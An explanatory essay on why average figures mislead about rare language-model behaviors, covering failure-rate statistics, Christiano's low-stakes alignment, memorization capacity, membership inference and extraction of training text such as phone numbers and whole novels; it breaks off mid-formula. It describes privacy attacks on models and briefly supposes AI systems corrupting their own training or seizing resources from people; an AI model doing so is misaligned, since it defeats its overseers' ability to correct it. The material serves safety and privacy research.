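# Why average-case capacity arguments mislead about rare model behaviors

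## What an average says about rare cases

An average-case capacity argument infers what a language model can do in a single case from a total or an average over many cases. Common figures include how much information a model stores per training example, what share of its training data an attacker has tampered with, and how many harmful answers it gives per hundred thousand. A low figure does not show that the model hasn't memorized a particular book, or that a particular user is at little risk.

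The averages are often correct, but they are weak evidence about rare behaviors, because those depend on the distribution and very different distributions can have the same average. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that standard tests reward a better mean and give researchers little reason to search exhaustively for rare failures. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) adds that benchmarks pool many people and contexts, so a high score can hide harm to a minority.

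### Basic terms

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its parameters are the numbers that determine this computation, and large models have billions of them. Training gradually adjusts the parameters until the model predicts its training text well.

Training loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average of a penalty calculated for each token in the training text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so it grows as the probability shrinks. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so a token to which the model gave probability 1/2 has a penalty of one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 has a penalty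 of three.

Training loss is also an average, so a mistake on one token in a billion adds only a billionth of its penalty to the loss, and training does little to correct it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that training for average-case performance can fail to control the probability of rare but very harmful events.

The model usually answers a prompt (the text that a user submits, also called a query) by sampling. It draws the next token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, adds that token to the text, and repeats. The same prompt can therefore get different answers. A prompt's elicitation probability for a given behavior is the chance that one sampled answer shows that behavior.

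The mean is the total divided by the number of items. A quantile is the value that a given share of the items do not exceed. Half of the items are at or below the 50% quantile, or median, and at most one in a thousand is above the 99.9% quantile. The tail is the far end of the distribution, where the extreme items are. A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few items account for a large share of the total, as with personal wealth.

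### From a small total to a harmless case

Average-case arguments about memorization, tampered data and harmful answers differ a good deal in their details, but they have the same skeleton:

1. Some total or mean is small.
2. Each example, prompt or user has a roughly equal share of it.
3. So no single example, prompt or user has much of it.

People who argue this way usually state the small total and the reassuring conclusion, but leave out the evenness premise, which is the claim that every item has an equal share. The conclusion doesn't follow without that premise, because the mean can be small even when one item has the whole total.

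A model's capacity is the largest total amount of information about its training data that it can hold. Dividing capacity by the number of training examples gives an average in bits per example, which sounds like a property of each example and makes it easy to miss the assumption that the information is spread evenly. If a model holds one million bits about 100,000 documents, the average is ten bits per document, about enough to single out one item among a thousand but far too little to reconstruct a page of text. But a million bits can also store 125,000 characters of plain text at eight bits per character, which is the length of a novella. The model could hold one complete document of that length and nothing about the other 99,999, and the average would still be ten bits.

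Whether the shares are equal has to be measured, and the answer can differ within a single test. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), models answered questions built from templates. Their failures were spread about evenly across the names, drinks and locations that filled the templates, but clustered at a few values of parameters such as n and x. Someone who checked only the names would have concluded that the shares were equal.

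### What a small mean does rule out

A mean is still worth something without any knowledge of the distribution. Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, covers any quantity that cannot be negative, such as bits stored or an elicitation probability:

fraction of items at or above t ≤ mean / t

The proof starts with the fraction f of items whose value is at least t. These items contribute at least f × t to the mean, and the other items contribute zero or more, so the mean is at least f × t.

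If a model's mean failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the inequality limits the share of prompts on which it fails at least half the time to 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. This rules out the possibility that the model fails half the time on 1 prompt in 100. A model that fails half the time on exactly 1 prompt in 5,000 and never fails on the rest reaches the limit, since its mean failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. A service that receives a hundred million different prompts a day could then have 20,000 prompts a day on which the model is as likely to fail as not.

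A small mean limits how many items can be bad but puts almost no limit on how bad the worst one can be. Among N items, the largest can be as high as N times the mean, if all the others are zero. For probabilities, this bound exceeds 1 once N is large enough, so it excludes nothing. Sharper bounds require some further fact about the spread of the values, such as the variance.

### Two models with the same mean

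Suppose that model A fails on every prompt with probability 0.0001, while model B always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never fails on the rest. If users draw their prompts at random from the same large pool, both models average 100 failures per million answers. But the elicitation probability for model A is 0.0001 at every quantile, whereas for model B, which is about as heavy-tailed as a model can be, it is 0 up to the 99.99% quantile and 1 beyond it.

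A developer now tests each model on 1,000 prompts from the pool, with one answer per prompt. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the expected number of events is np, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Here p is 0.0001 and n is 1,000, so the expected number of failures is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 9.5%. Either model passes without a failure about 90% of the time, in which case the developer cannot tell A from B, or either of them from a model that never fails.

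Sampling each prompt more often makes model A easier to catch, but not model B. Suppose the developer samples each of the 1,000 prompts 10,000 times, for ten million answers in all. Model A will now show about 1,000 failures, and almost certainly at least one. The expected number of failures for model B is also 1,000, but about 90% of the time the developer will see zero, because none of the 1,000 prompts is a bad one. About 9% of the time the developer will see exactly 10,000 failures, all from one prompt.

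The developer can find model B's failures by testing more prompts. With one answer to each of 30,000 different prompts, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from either model, using less than a hundredth as many answers as the earlier ten million.

| Test | Chance that model A shows no failure | Chance that model B shows no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 90% | 90% |
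| 1,000 prompts, 10,000 answers each | practically 0 | 90% |
| 30,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 5% | 5% |
| 10 million prompts, 1 answer each | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula behind this result. Write x for the expected score on a randomly chosen question and σ² for the variance of repeated answers to one question. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the measured mean is

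(Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

where E[σ²] is the average of σ² over questions. The variance between questions and the variance between answers simply add up, and repeated sampling shrinks only the part that comes from the answers. In model A all of the variance lies between answers, so K = 10,000 cuts it ten-thousandfold. In model B all of it lies between prompts, and K makes no difference. Miller also recommends a shortcut for questions with one-token answers, which is to read the probability of the answer directly from the model instead of sampling. That would expose model A immediately, since every prompt would show a failure probability of 0.0001, and it would leave model B exactly as hidden as before.

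A user who gets a bad answer from model A can ask again and will almost certainly get a good one, but model B fails every time on its bad prompt, and anyone who wants to cause the failure can pass that prompt on. Real models mix the two patterns, so *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calls for evaluations that cover rare events among both inputs and outputs.

The example assumes that the test prompts come from the same pool as the users' prompts, which favors the developer. If users send a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, adding more test prompts of the old kind will never reveal it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies this gap as one reason why forecasts of failures in deployment are too low.

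### When a test finds nothing

When a test finds no failures, the measured failure rate is zero. The usual standard error for pass-or-fail scores is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the measured rate and n is the number of answers, so it is also zero. A developer who took this literally would be certain, after ten answers without a failure, that the model never fails.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley had set out in 1983. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is about 3/n. The bound is the largest p at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time, so (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, so p ≈ 3/n. The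 approximation is good for n above 30 and tolerable at 20, where it gives 15% against an exact 14%. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the clean record was compatible with a true risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

For the developer with 1,000 clean prompts, the bound is 0.3%, thirty times the actual failure rate of models A and B. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean trials, and for much rarer failures the number of trials soon becomes impossible to run. Aircraft designers work to a catastrophic-failure probability below one in a billion per flight hour. To demonstrate this directly, they would need three billion hours without a failure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* notes that they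 instead treat the figure as a target, which they argue the design meets, and do not claim to have measured it.

The rule depends on two conditions. The first is that the trials resemble the cases that matter. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested a program that translated plain English into a formal engineering language, with a checker that sent faulty output back for another attempt. All 604 test cases ended without an error, which gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the error rate. The paper states that this bound applies only to cases from the mixture it tested, not to arbitrary inputs.

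The trials must also be independent. Suppose the developer counts model B's ten million clean answers as ten million trials. The rule of three then gives a bound of 3 in ten million, but the true rate is 1 in 10,000, more than three hundred times higher. Only the 1,000 prompts were independent draws, so the valid bound is still 0.3%. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way, and treating similar questions as independent is the same mistake. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and when Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error was three times as large.

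The bound is the highest failure rate that fits the data reasonably well, not an estimate of the actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that such bounds can backfire when people use them as cautious inputs to later calculations. If a system has ten components and each has passed a hundred trials, each bound is 3%, and adding them up gives a failure rate of 30% for a system that nobody has seen fail. The paper recommends explicitly including whatever else is known about the risk in the calculation.

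Some methods reach further into the tail than np allows. Developers can use red teams, people or programs that search for prompts on which a model fails, and this is often the fastest way to find a prompt like model B's bad one. But a red team chooses prompts that are likely to work, so its success rate doesn't show how often ordinary prompts fail. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to both search for failures and estimate their probability. The method scores every answer for severity, keeps the prompts with the worst answers, generates variations that are at least as bad, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, six rounds reach events with a probability of about one in a million, because the shares multiply. Eshra and colleagues applied it to answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves,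 where severity comes in degrees. The method would probably miss model B's bad prompt, because that prompt fails completely while every other prompt is perfect, leaving no partly bad answers to guide the search. The estimated probabilities also refer to an artificial distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

### When a mean is enough

For some questions, such as how many refunds a company should budget for, it doesn't matter how failures are distributed. The expected number of failures is np whether they are spread out or concentrated, so the company can treat models A and B alike. It needs only the mean failure rate and the number of uses. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) stresses that even a very small failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses.

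A mean is enough to judge safety when harms are small, add up without making each other worse, and have a cause that someone can correct before much damage accumulates. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) describes such a setting. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, so that only its average behavior matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the inputs change and the system starts to behave badly, retraining on the new inputs repairs it, and the losses in the meantime are tolerable. This condition is demanding because it requires, for example, that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

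Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most damage a single decision can do, and let k be the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from what has happened. The aim is for the system to fall short of a well-aligned one by at most a constant times ρk√T over T decisions. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this type for a simple class of learning problems that does not include neural networks. Christiano thinks it reasonable to expect something similar for neural networks, but has no proof.

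Some safety arguments include this condition explicitly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI research assistant is safe. Much of the argument is meant to show that the assistant errs in no more than a small fraction of cases. A separate claim, which needs its own defense, is that errors at this rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. To make that claim plausible, the paper supposes that the assistant runs in a data center without outside connections for perhaps twelve hours at a time, and that the whole facility is reset after each run. This setup is chosen so that the average error rate is the right thing to measure.

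In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can be enough to cause serious harm. Christiano's earlier essay *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people will not accept it even once. It scores a system separately on the probability of a catastrophe and on the reward the system earns if none occurs. Separate scores prevent good work from offsetting a catastrophe, which an ordinary average would allow.

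In principle, a mean could be enough to calculate the risk even in this case. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a hundred million per answer, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a hundred million independent answers is 63% for models like A and B alike. But by the rule of three, the developer would need about three hundred million trials without a catastrophe to establish a rate that low. The calculation also assumes that prompts arrive at random, which is false once someone has found model B's bad prompt and sends it deliberately.

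Low stakes do not make a system safe either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change must happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Things could still go badly wrong there if people could not understand what the AI systems were doing, because each piece would look harmless. An average harm rate would miss this damage, since it includes only the harms that whoever computes it can recognize.

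## How many bits a language model can store

Estimating how much a model stores per training example requires a figure for its total capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this for small GPT-style models and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. Large models train on far more data than this capacity could hold, and some researchers infer that the data is fairly safe from extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce training text. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026), for example, cites Morris and colleagues to support the claim that extraction is difficult because datasets are often far larger than models.

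Later work has generally supported the estimate of total capacity. Inferring from that total how much a model stores about a single text is much weaker, and an appendix to the same paper contains some of the evidence against that inference.

### Memorization as compression

Many earlier studies counted a text as memorized if researchers could get the model to output it. Morris and colleagues object that a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string, and that a model can sometimes work out a training text without having stored it. For example, a model that has learned arithmetic can answer "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?" whether or not the question was in its training data.

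They measure memorization through compression instead. Arithmetic coding, a standard method, turns any model that predicts text into a compressor. If the model gives a text probability p, the compressed text takes about −log₂ p bits, the sum of the penalties for its tokens. A model that shortens a text this way must contain some information that helps predict it.

Much of that information may be general, since a model that has learned English can compress English sentences it has never seen. So the method needs a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the kind of data in question. Write θ for the reference model, θ̂ for the trained model and x for a training text. The unintended memorization of x is

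−log₂ p(x | θ) + log₂ max{p(x | θ̂), p(x | θ)}

The amount memorized is the number of bits needed to compress the text with the reference model alone, minus the number needed with either the reference model or the trained model, whichever predicts the text better. If a sentence takes 160 bits with the reference model and 100 with the trained one, the trained model has memorized 60 bits of it. If the trained model predicts the sentence worse than the reference model does, it has memorized zero bits. Whatever else the trained model has learned about the data counts as generalization.

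The paper then proves a proposition that links single examples to the total. For n independent examples X₁ to Xₙ that make up a dataset X,

Σ mem(Xᵢ) ≤ mem(X) ≤ H(θ̂)

where mem is unintended memorization, here in a version defined for random variables, and H(θ̂) is the information content of the trained model. The second inequality holds because a model cannot contain more information about its data than it contains altogether. The first follows from the independence of the examples. Once general knowledge is set aside, no example reveals anything about another, so the model's information about one cannot double as information about the next. The sum can fall short of the total because a model might store a fact about two examples jointly, such as whether two random bits are equal, which reveals nothing about either bit alone.

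The proposition limits only the sum, and leaves open how the model divides it among the examples.

### Filling models with random strings

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues needed data that a model couldn't predict from general knowledge, so they generated sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Because the sequences have no pattern to learn, a trained model that compresses one to 500 bits must have stored the other 204 bits.

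They trained models of the GPT-2 design, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, for a million steps each. The models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount stored rose and then leveled off at a maximum roughly proportional to the number of parameters. This maximum averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models in 16-bit precision (bf16) and 3.83 for models in 32-bit precision (fp32), so doubling the bits used for each parameter added only 9% to the capacity. These figures are lower bounds, because training does not necessarily find the parameters that would store the most.

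The appendix adds that as a dataset grows, the model divides its memorization equally among the data points. The averaging argument depends on this even division, but the supporting measurement shows only that total memorization stays constant, which would be true however it was divided.

### What happens with real text

The experiments with text used FineWeb, a large deduplicated collection of web pages. Morris and colleagues cut it into sequences of 64 tokens and removed duplicates again, because 1–2% of the shortened sequences were repeats. As with random strings, models memorized more as the dataset grew, until they reached capacity. With still more data, memorization fell and the models became better at predicting unseen text. One theory is that a model at capacity can only improve by storing patterns that many texts share.

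They also tested extraction by giving each model the first 32 tokens of a sequence and taking the most probable continuation. When the training set was very small, this recovered every training sequence. As the training set grew, the extraction rate fell but leveled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for 10,000 sequences the models had never seen. The paper concludes that, for large training sets without duplicates, all successful extraction comes from generalization.

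This is good evidence for the averaging view, at least for ordinary web text that occurs once. But it compares two averages, and that comparison could miss a small group of memorized texts. Suppose the models could complete 1% of unseen sequences. With 10,000 test sequences, the standard error of that rate is 0.1 percentage points. That equals a thousand sequences in a training set of a million, so several hundred memorized ones would make no visible difference.

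In the appendix, Morris and colleagues examine which texts a model with 20 million parameters memorized. They had trained it on English text past the point where it was full. For each training text they calculated a TF-IDF score, which is high when the text contains words that are rare in the dataset. Among texts with any unintended memorization, those with rarer words were memorized more. The text with the highest score, a line of Japanese, was the third most memorized, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token. Seventeen of the twenty most memorized texts contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The paper gives the size of the training set as 260,000 texts in one place and 65,536 in others, but on either figure the model was full and its average memorization per text was low.

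Repetition cannot explain this result, since the dataset had no duplicates. The reason may be that what the model learns from English does little to help it predict a Japanese sentence, so it can reduce its loss there only by storing the sentence. The appendix also compares how well two models of equal size compressed random strings and text. The results for random strings formed a bell curve, while those for text were much more spread out and had a long tail. Random strings were the right choice for measuring the total, but they are unusually favorable to the assumption of equal shares because they are all equally hard to predict.

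The estimate also depends on the reference model, which in the text experiments was a larger model trained on a superset of the same data. Anything the larger model had memorized would count as general knowledge, so the method may understate how much the smaller model stored about some texts.

### Other measurements of capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, earlier found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter by counting facts. They generated biographies of invented people, trained models on them, and calculated the smallest number of bits that could hold the facts each model had learned. The count covers facts that a model can use to answer questions, rather than the wording of a text. The models reached 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Compressing a trained model's parameters to 4 bits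 each reduced its capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the biographies with seven times as much junk text. The models then stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge, although each fact still appeared 100 times. When the useful texts began with a special token, the reduction was a factor of 2 instead of 20. So even when the number of parameters and repetitions is fixed, the amount a model stores about one part of the data depends heavily on what else is in the data and how easily the model can distinguish the two.

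Estimates from 2026 vary with the setup. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to small models that had to memorize a single random label for each short input, and found a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter. They also trained models on arithmetic problems that follow a rule. Some of these models had more than enough capacity to memorize the training problems, but learned the rule straight away instead. A model may therefore store much less about its examples than its capacity allows.

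Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the capacity of LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters that people train on top of a fixed model and often share separately. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, depending on their size and on which parts of the model they modified. Training every parameter of the same model gave 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found in fp32. Measured capacity was 14–34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000.

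| Measurement | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5 (bf16), 3.8 (fp32) |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, each seen 100 times | 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random token sequences, all parameters trained | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random token sequences, LoRA adapters | 2.0–3.4 |

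In another experiment, Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in some of the answers in the training data and trained the same adapter in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on the given answers, the adapter stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of that in eight-digit ones. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for good answers it generates itself, the adapter stored none of the secrets, because the model rarely or never generated them. Both versions had the same number of parameters in the same places, so a developer could not have used a capacity figure to tell which one had stored the secrets.

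An eight-digit number carries only about 27 bits. One of the smaller adapters had 38,400 parameters and stored 3.06 bits in each, or about 117,500 bits in all, enough for about 4,400 such numbers.

### From bits per parameter to a novel

Morris and colleagues trained models with at most 20 million parameters on random strings. Nobody has directly checked whether their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is 3,500 times as large. If it does, the larger model can store 252 billion bits. If that model trains on 15 trillion tokens, the amount the paper gives for one of the Llama 3 models, its capacity averages 0.017 bits per token.

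A model with a good general knowledge of English might need another 2.5 bits per token to reproduce a novel word for word. This figure is an assumption, and a predictable novel would need less. At that rate, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes 250,000 bits. Its equal share of the model's capacity is only 1,680 bits, enough for about 670 tokens, or a page or two. Anyone who assumes equal shares will conclude that the model cannot contain the novel.

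But 250,000 bits is only a millionth of 252 billion. The model has room for the novel if it stores a little less about other things, and models have memorized some well-known novels.

The bound does limit how much of the whole dataset the model can memorize. At 2.5 bits per token, storing all 15 trillion tokens would take 37.5 trillion bits, about 150 times the model's capacity. The model can therefore store at most 0.67% of its training data word for word, and less in practice because it also has to store grammar, facts and skills, so it cannot be a compressed copy of everything it was trained on. However, 0.67% is still about 100 billion tokens, or a million novels, and the bound does not determine which parts of the data those tokens come from.

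The disagreement over bits per parameter makes little difference here. Even at Song and Ye's figure of 0.785 bits, the model could hold 220,000 novels. Capacity alone would rule out one particular novel only if the model could store less than 0.000004 bits per parameter.

A rough capacity figure can be useful, however, for questions about totals. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses one to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. A model needs a certain number of parameters to store a given number of facts, so the share of obscure questions it answers correctly is evidence of its size. Li fitted this relationship on 93 models of known size, and the resulting estimates are accurate to within a factor of about three in either direction. Which facts a model has stored doesn't matter for these estimates, as long as the questions are a fair sample.

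### Membership inference on the average example

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behavior whether a given example was in its training data. It is usually easier than extraction. In some text experiments by Morris and colleagues, membership inference scored 0.97 even though they could extract nothing.

Their attack is a simple one: it calculates the model's loss on a text and guesses that the text was in the training data if the loss is below some cutoff. They report its success as an F1 score, which combines the share of "member" guesses that are right with the share of actual members that the attack finds. Random guessing scores 0.5 in their setup. They fitted the results with the formula

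F1 = ½ × (1 + c₁ × σ(c₂ × (r + c₃)))

where r is the size of the dataset relative to the capacity of the model, σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), and the constants are c₁ = 1.34, c₂ = −0.034 and c₃ = −33.14. (The paper prints the ratio the other way up, but the constants only produce the behavior it describes if the dataset size is on top.) When the dataset is small, the score is close to 1. As the dataset grows, the score falls to 0.5.

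To test the formula, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, on three datasets sized to produce scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55. The observed scores were 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55. A model with 125 million parameters missed the middle prediction by more, scoring 0.66 instead of 0.75, but the trend clearly matched the formula. Current models train on at least a hundred tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the formula predicts a score of 0.5. Morris and colleagues conclude that most modern language models have too much training data for reliable membership inference "on the average datapoint".

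The qualification in that wording matters because an attack that identified 1,000 people with certainty in a dataset of 100 million, and guessed about everyone else, would still have an F1 score of 0.5 to several decimal places.

### Tests aimed at the most exposed records

An attacker can expose some people without being right about everyone. An attack's true-positive rate is the share of members it correctly identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. A stricter cutoff lowers both. Researchers often summarize this trade-off in a single number, the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member and equals 0.5 for random guessing.

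In 2022 Carlini and colleagues argued that the AUC is the wrong measure of an attack. Their reason, quoted in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025), is that the AUC averages over all false-positive rates, and more than half of it comes from rates above 50%, where no attack is useful. They proposed reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. The two measures can disagree in both directions. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) tested models trained on heart recordings. Some had an AUC moderately above 0.5 but almost no true positives at a false-positive rate of 1%, while others with a moderate AUC let an attacker confidently identify a sizable share of the patients.

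Carlini and colleagues also introduced a stronger attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many models similar to the target, some with a given example and some without it. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group's scores on that example and checks which curve better fits the target model's score. LiRA therefore accounts for how difficult each example is, whereas the loss attack applies the same cutoff to easy and difficult texts.

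Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, point out that even the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is an average over all members. They imagine a system that publishes whether one particular person is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a test on a dataset D with |D| records, every attack on this system satisfies

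true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + 1/|D|

With 50,000 records, the best attack beats guessing by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the system would pass any ordinary privacy test. Adding more records would further improve the system's test result but would not help the one person whose privacy it violates.

The same paper shows a milder form of this problem in real data. The experiment used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled photographs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 4% of members across the dataset. For the most exposed image, it succeeded in 99.9% of the cases where the image was in the training data. The rate fell to 63% among the 500 most exposed images. Many of the most exposed images had a wrong label or an odd subject, such as a ship on land.

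These were image classifiers, and conditions favored the attacker. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that LiRA does considerably worse against models whose developers use standard techniques to prevent overfitting. They also object that most tests assume that half of the candidates are members. At the rates that Aerni and colleagues measured across CIFAR-10, 98% of the attack's accusations would be right if half of the candidates were members, but only 29% if one in a hundred were. The lower share of members protects the most exposed image much less, since 91% of accusations against it would still be right.

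Jebreel and colleagues report that the set of records flagged at very low false-positive rates changes a great deal when they retrain the model. The 99.9% figure is a probability over thousands of training runs, so this instability does not affect it. But a developer who tests one model once cannot rely on the resulting list of exposed records.

The strongest evidence for the averaging view in language models comes from Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models to run LiRA against models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. After one pass through a dataset of typical size, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. Repeated passes made the attack more successful, and one model's AUC reached 0.797 after ten passes.

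Hayes and colleagues also looked at individual examples. For many of them, the chance of a correct verdict was close to one half and varied enough from run to run that the order of the training data could flip the verdict. Longer texts, texts with rarer words and texts that came late in training were more vulnerable to the attack. From about 14 million candidates, they then took the 1,000 that LiRA most confidently called members of one model's training data. Only 713 were members. This is far better than chance, but the attack was still wrong on 29% of its most confident guesses, so the tail in this model was not very long.

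### Why membership and extraction come apart

Hayes and colleagues next tried to extract the 713 members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. The easiest text had a probability of about 1 in 100,000 per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it at least once. The researchers found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction.

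Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, explain why membership inference can be easy when extraction is hard, and the reverse. Let p₀ be the probability that a model produces a certain text if the text was not in its training data, and p₁ the probability if it was. Membership inference depends on how much larger p₁ is than p₀, while extraction depends only on p₁. If training on a text raises its probability from 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−10</sup>, an attacker may be able to detect the change easily but will almost never see the model produce the text. If training raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.55, membership is hard to detect, but the model produces the text 55% of the time.

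The point extends to formal privacy guarantees. Differential privacy is a property of training methods that limits how much any one example can affect the result, with a parameter ε that is smaller for stronger protection. In its simplest form, it implies the bound

p₁ ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> / (e<sup>ε</sup> − 1 + 1/p₀)

With ε = 1 and a p₀ of one in a billion, p₁ can be at most about 2.7 in a billion, so the guarantee protects a password that nobody could guess. With a p₀ of 0.5, p₁ can be as high as 0.73. Liu and colleagues use this bound to argue that resistance to membership inference does not imply resistance to extraction, and they argue similarly for the converse. Because their proofs compare upper limits on the two risks, they show that a guarantee against one is not a guarantee against the other, but not that any particular model leaks.

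Texts with a high p₀ include famous passages that many other documents quote. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) makes the same point about its own privacy method, noting that a model can produce a string for reasons unrelated to the private copy. This may not bother a person who wants to keep a medical record secret, since the leak does not come from the record, but it probably will bother a publisher whose book the model reproduces.

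The type of attack also affects how closely the two risks seem to be related. When Liu and colleagues tested a small model fine-tuned on emails, extraction correlated more strongly with attacks based on plain loss than with attacks that correct for how difficult each text is. Plain loss reflects p₁ itself, while the corrected scores reflect the gain over p₀. Hayes and colleagues used LiRA, which makes this correction, so they searched for extractable texts among those with the largest gains. Other texts may have been easier to extract. Their failure to extract any of the 713 is therefore weak evidence about the other seven million or so texts in the training set.

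*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) searched more directly, in Pythia-6.9B, a model whose training data is public. The model looked safe on the usual measure. Maricato built a classifier that guessed from a document's words alone whether it was in the training data. Adding information from the model's answers raised the AUC by only 0.009, which was not statistically significant. Maricato then took 500 training documents that contained an email address or telephone number, gave the model the text just before it, and sampled 32 continuations for each document. For 83 documents (16.6%), the model produced the exact address or number, and did not produce it after unrelated text. The rate was 36% for code and similar material and 12% for prose.

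The comparison with an unrelated text rules out addresses that the model produces everywhere. Some of the 83 may still be addresses that the model guessed from a name and an employer mentioned just before, which Morris and colleagues would count as generalization, or addresses that it learned from other documents. The 500 documents were not a random sample, since all of them contained something to leak. But a random telephone number is hard to guess, and storing one takes only a few dozen bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model of this size would have room for about 25 billion bits.

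## Books memorized whole by models that memorize little on average

Some models have stored whole novels. Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Yet it memorized only about 0.6% of the passages that researchers sampled at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) report both findings in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They ran more than 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

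### How likely a model is to continue a passage

The standard extraction test, like the one Morris and colleagues used, has a yes-or-no result. Researchers usually give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage (the prefix) and check whether its most probable continuation exactly matches the other 50 (the suffix). But models in ordinary use sample their answers, so the same prefix can produce the suffix on one attempt and something else on the next.

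For this reason Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. Their method, probabilistic extraction, multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the suffix:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

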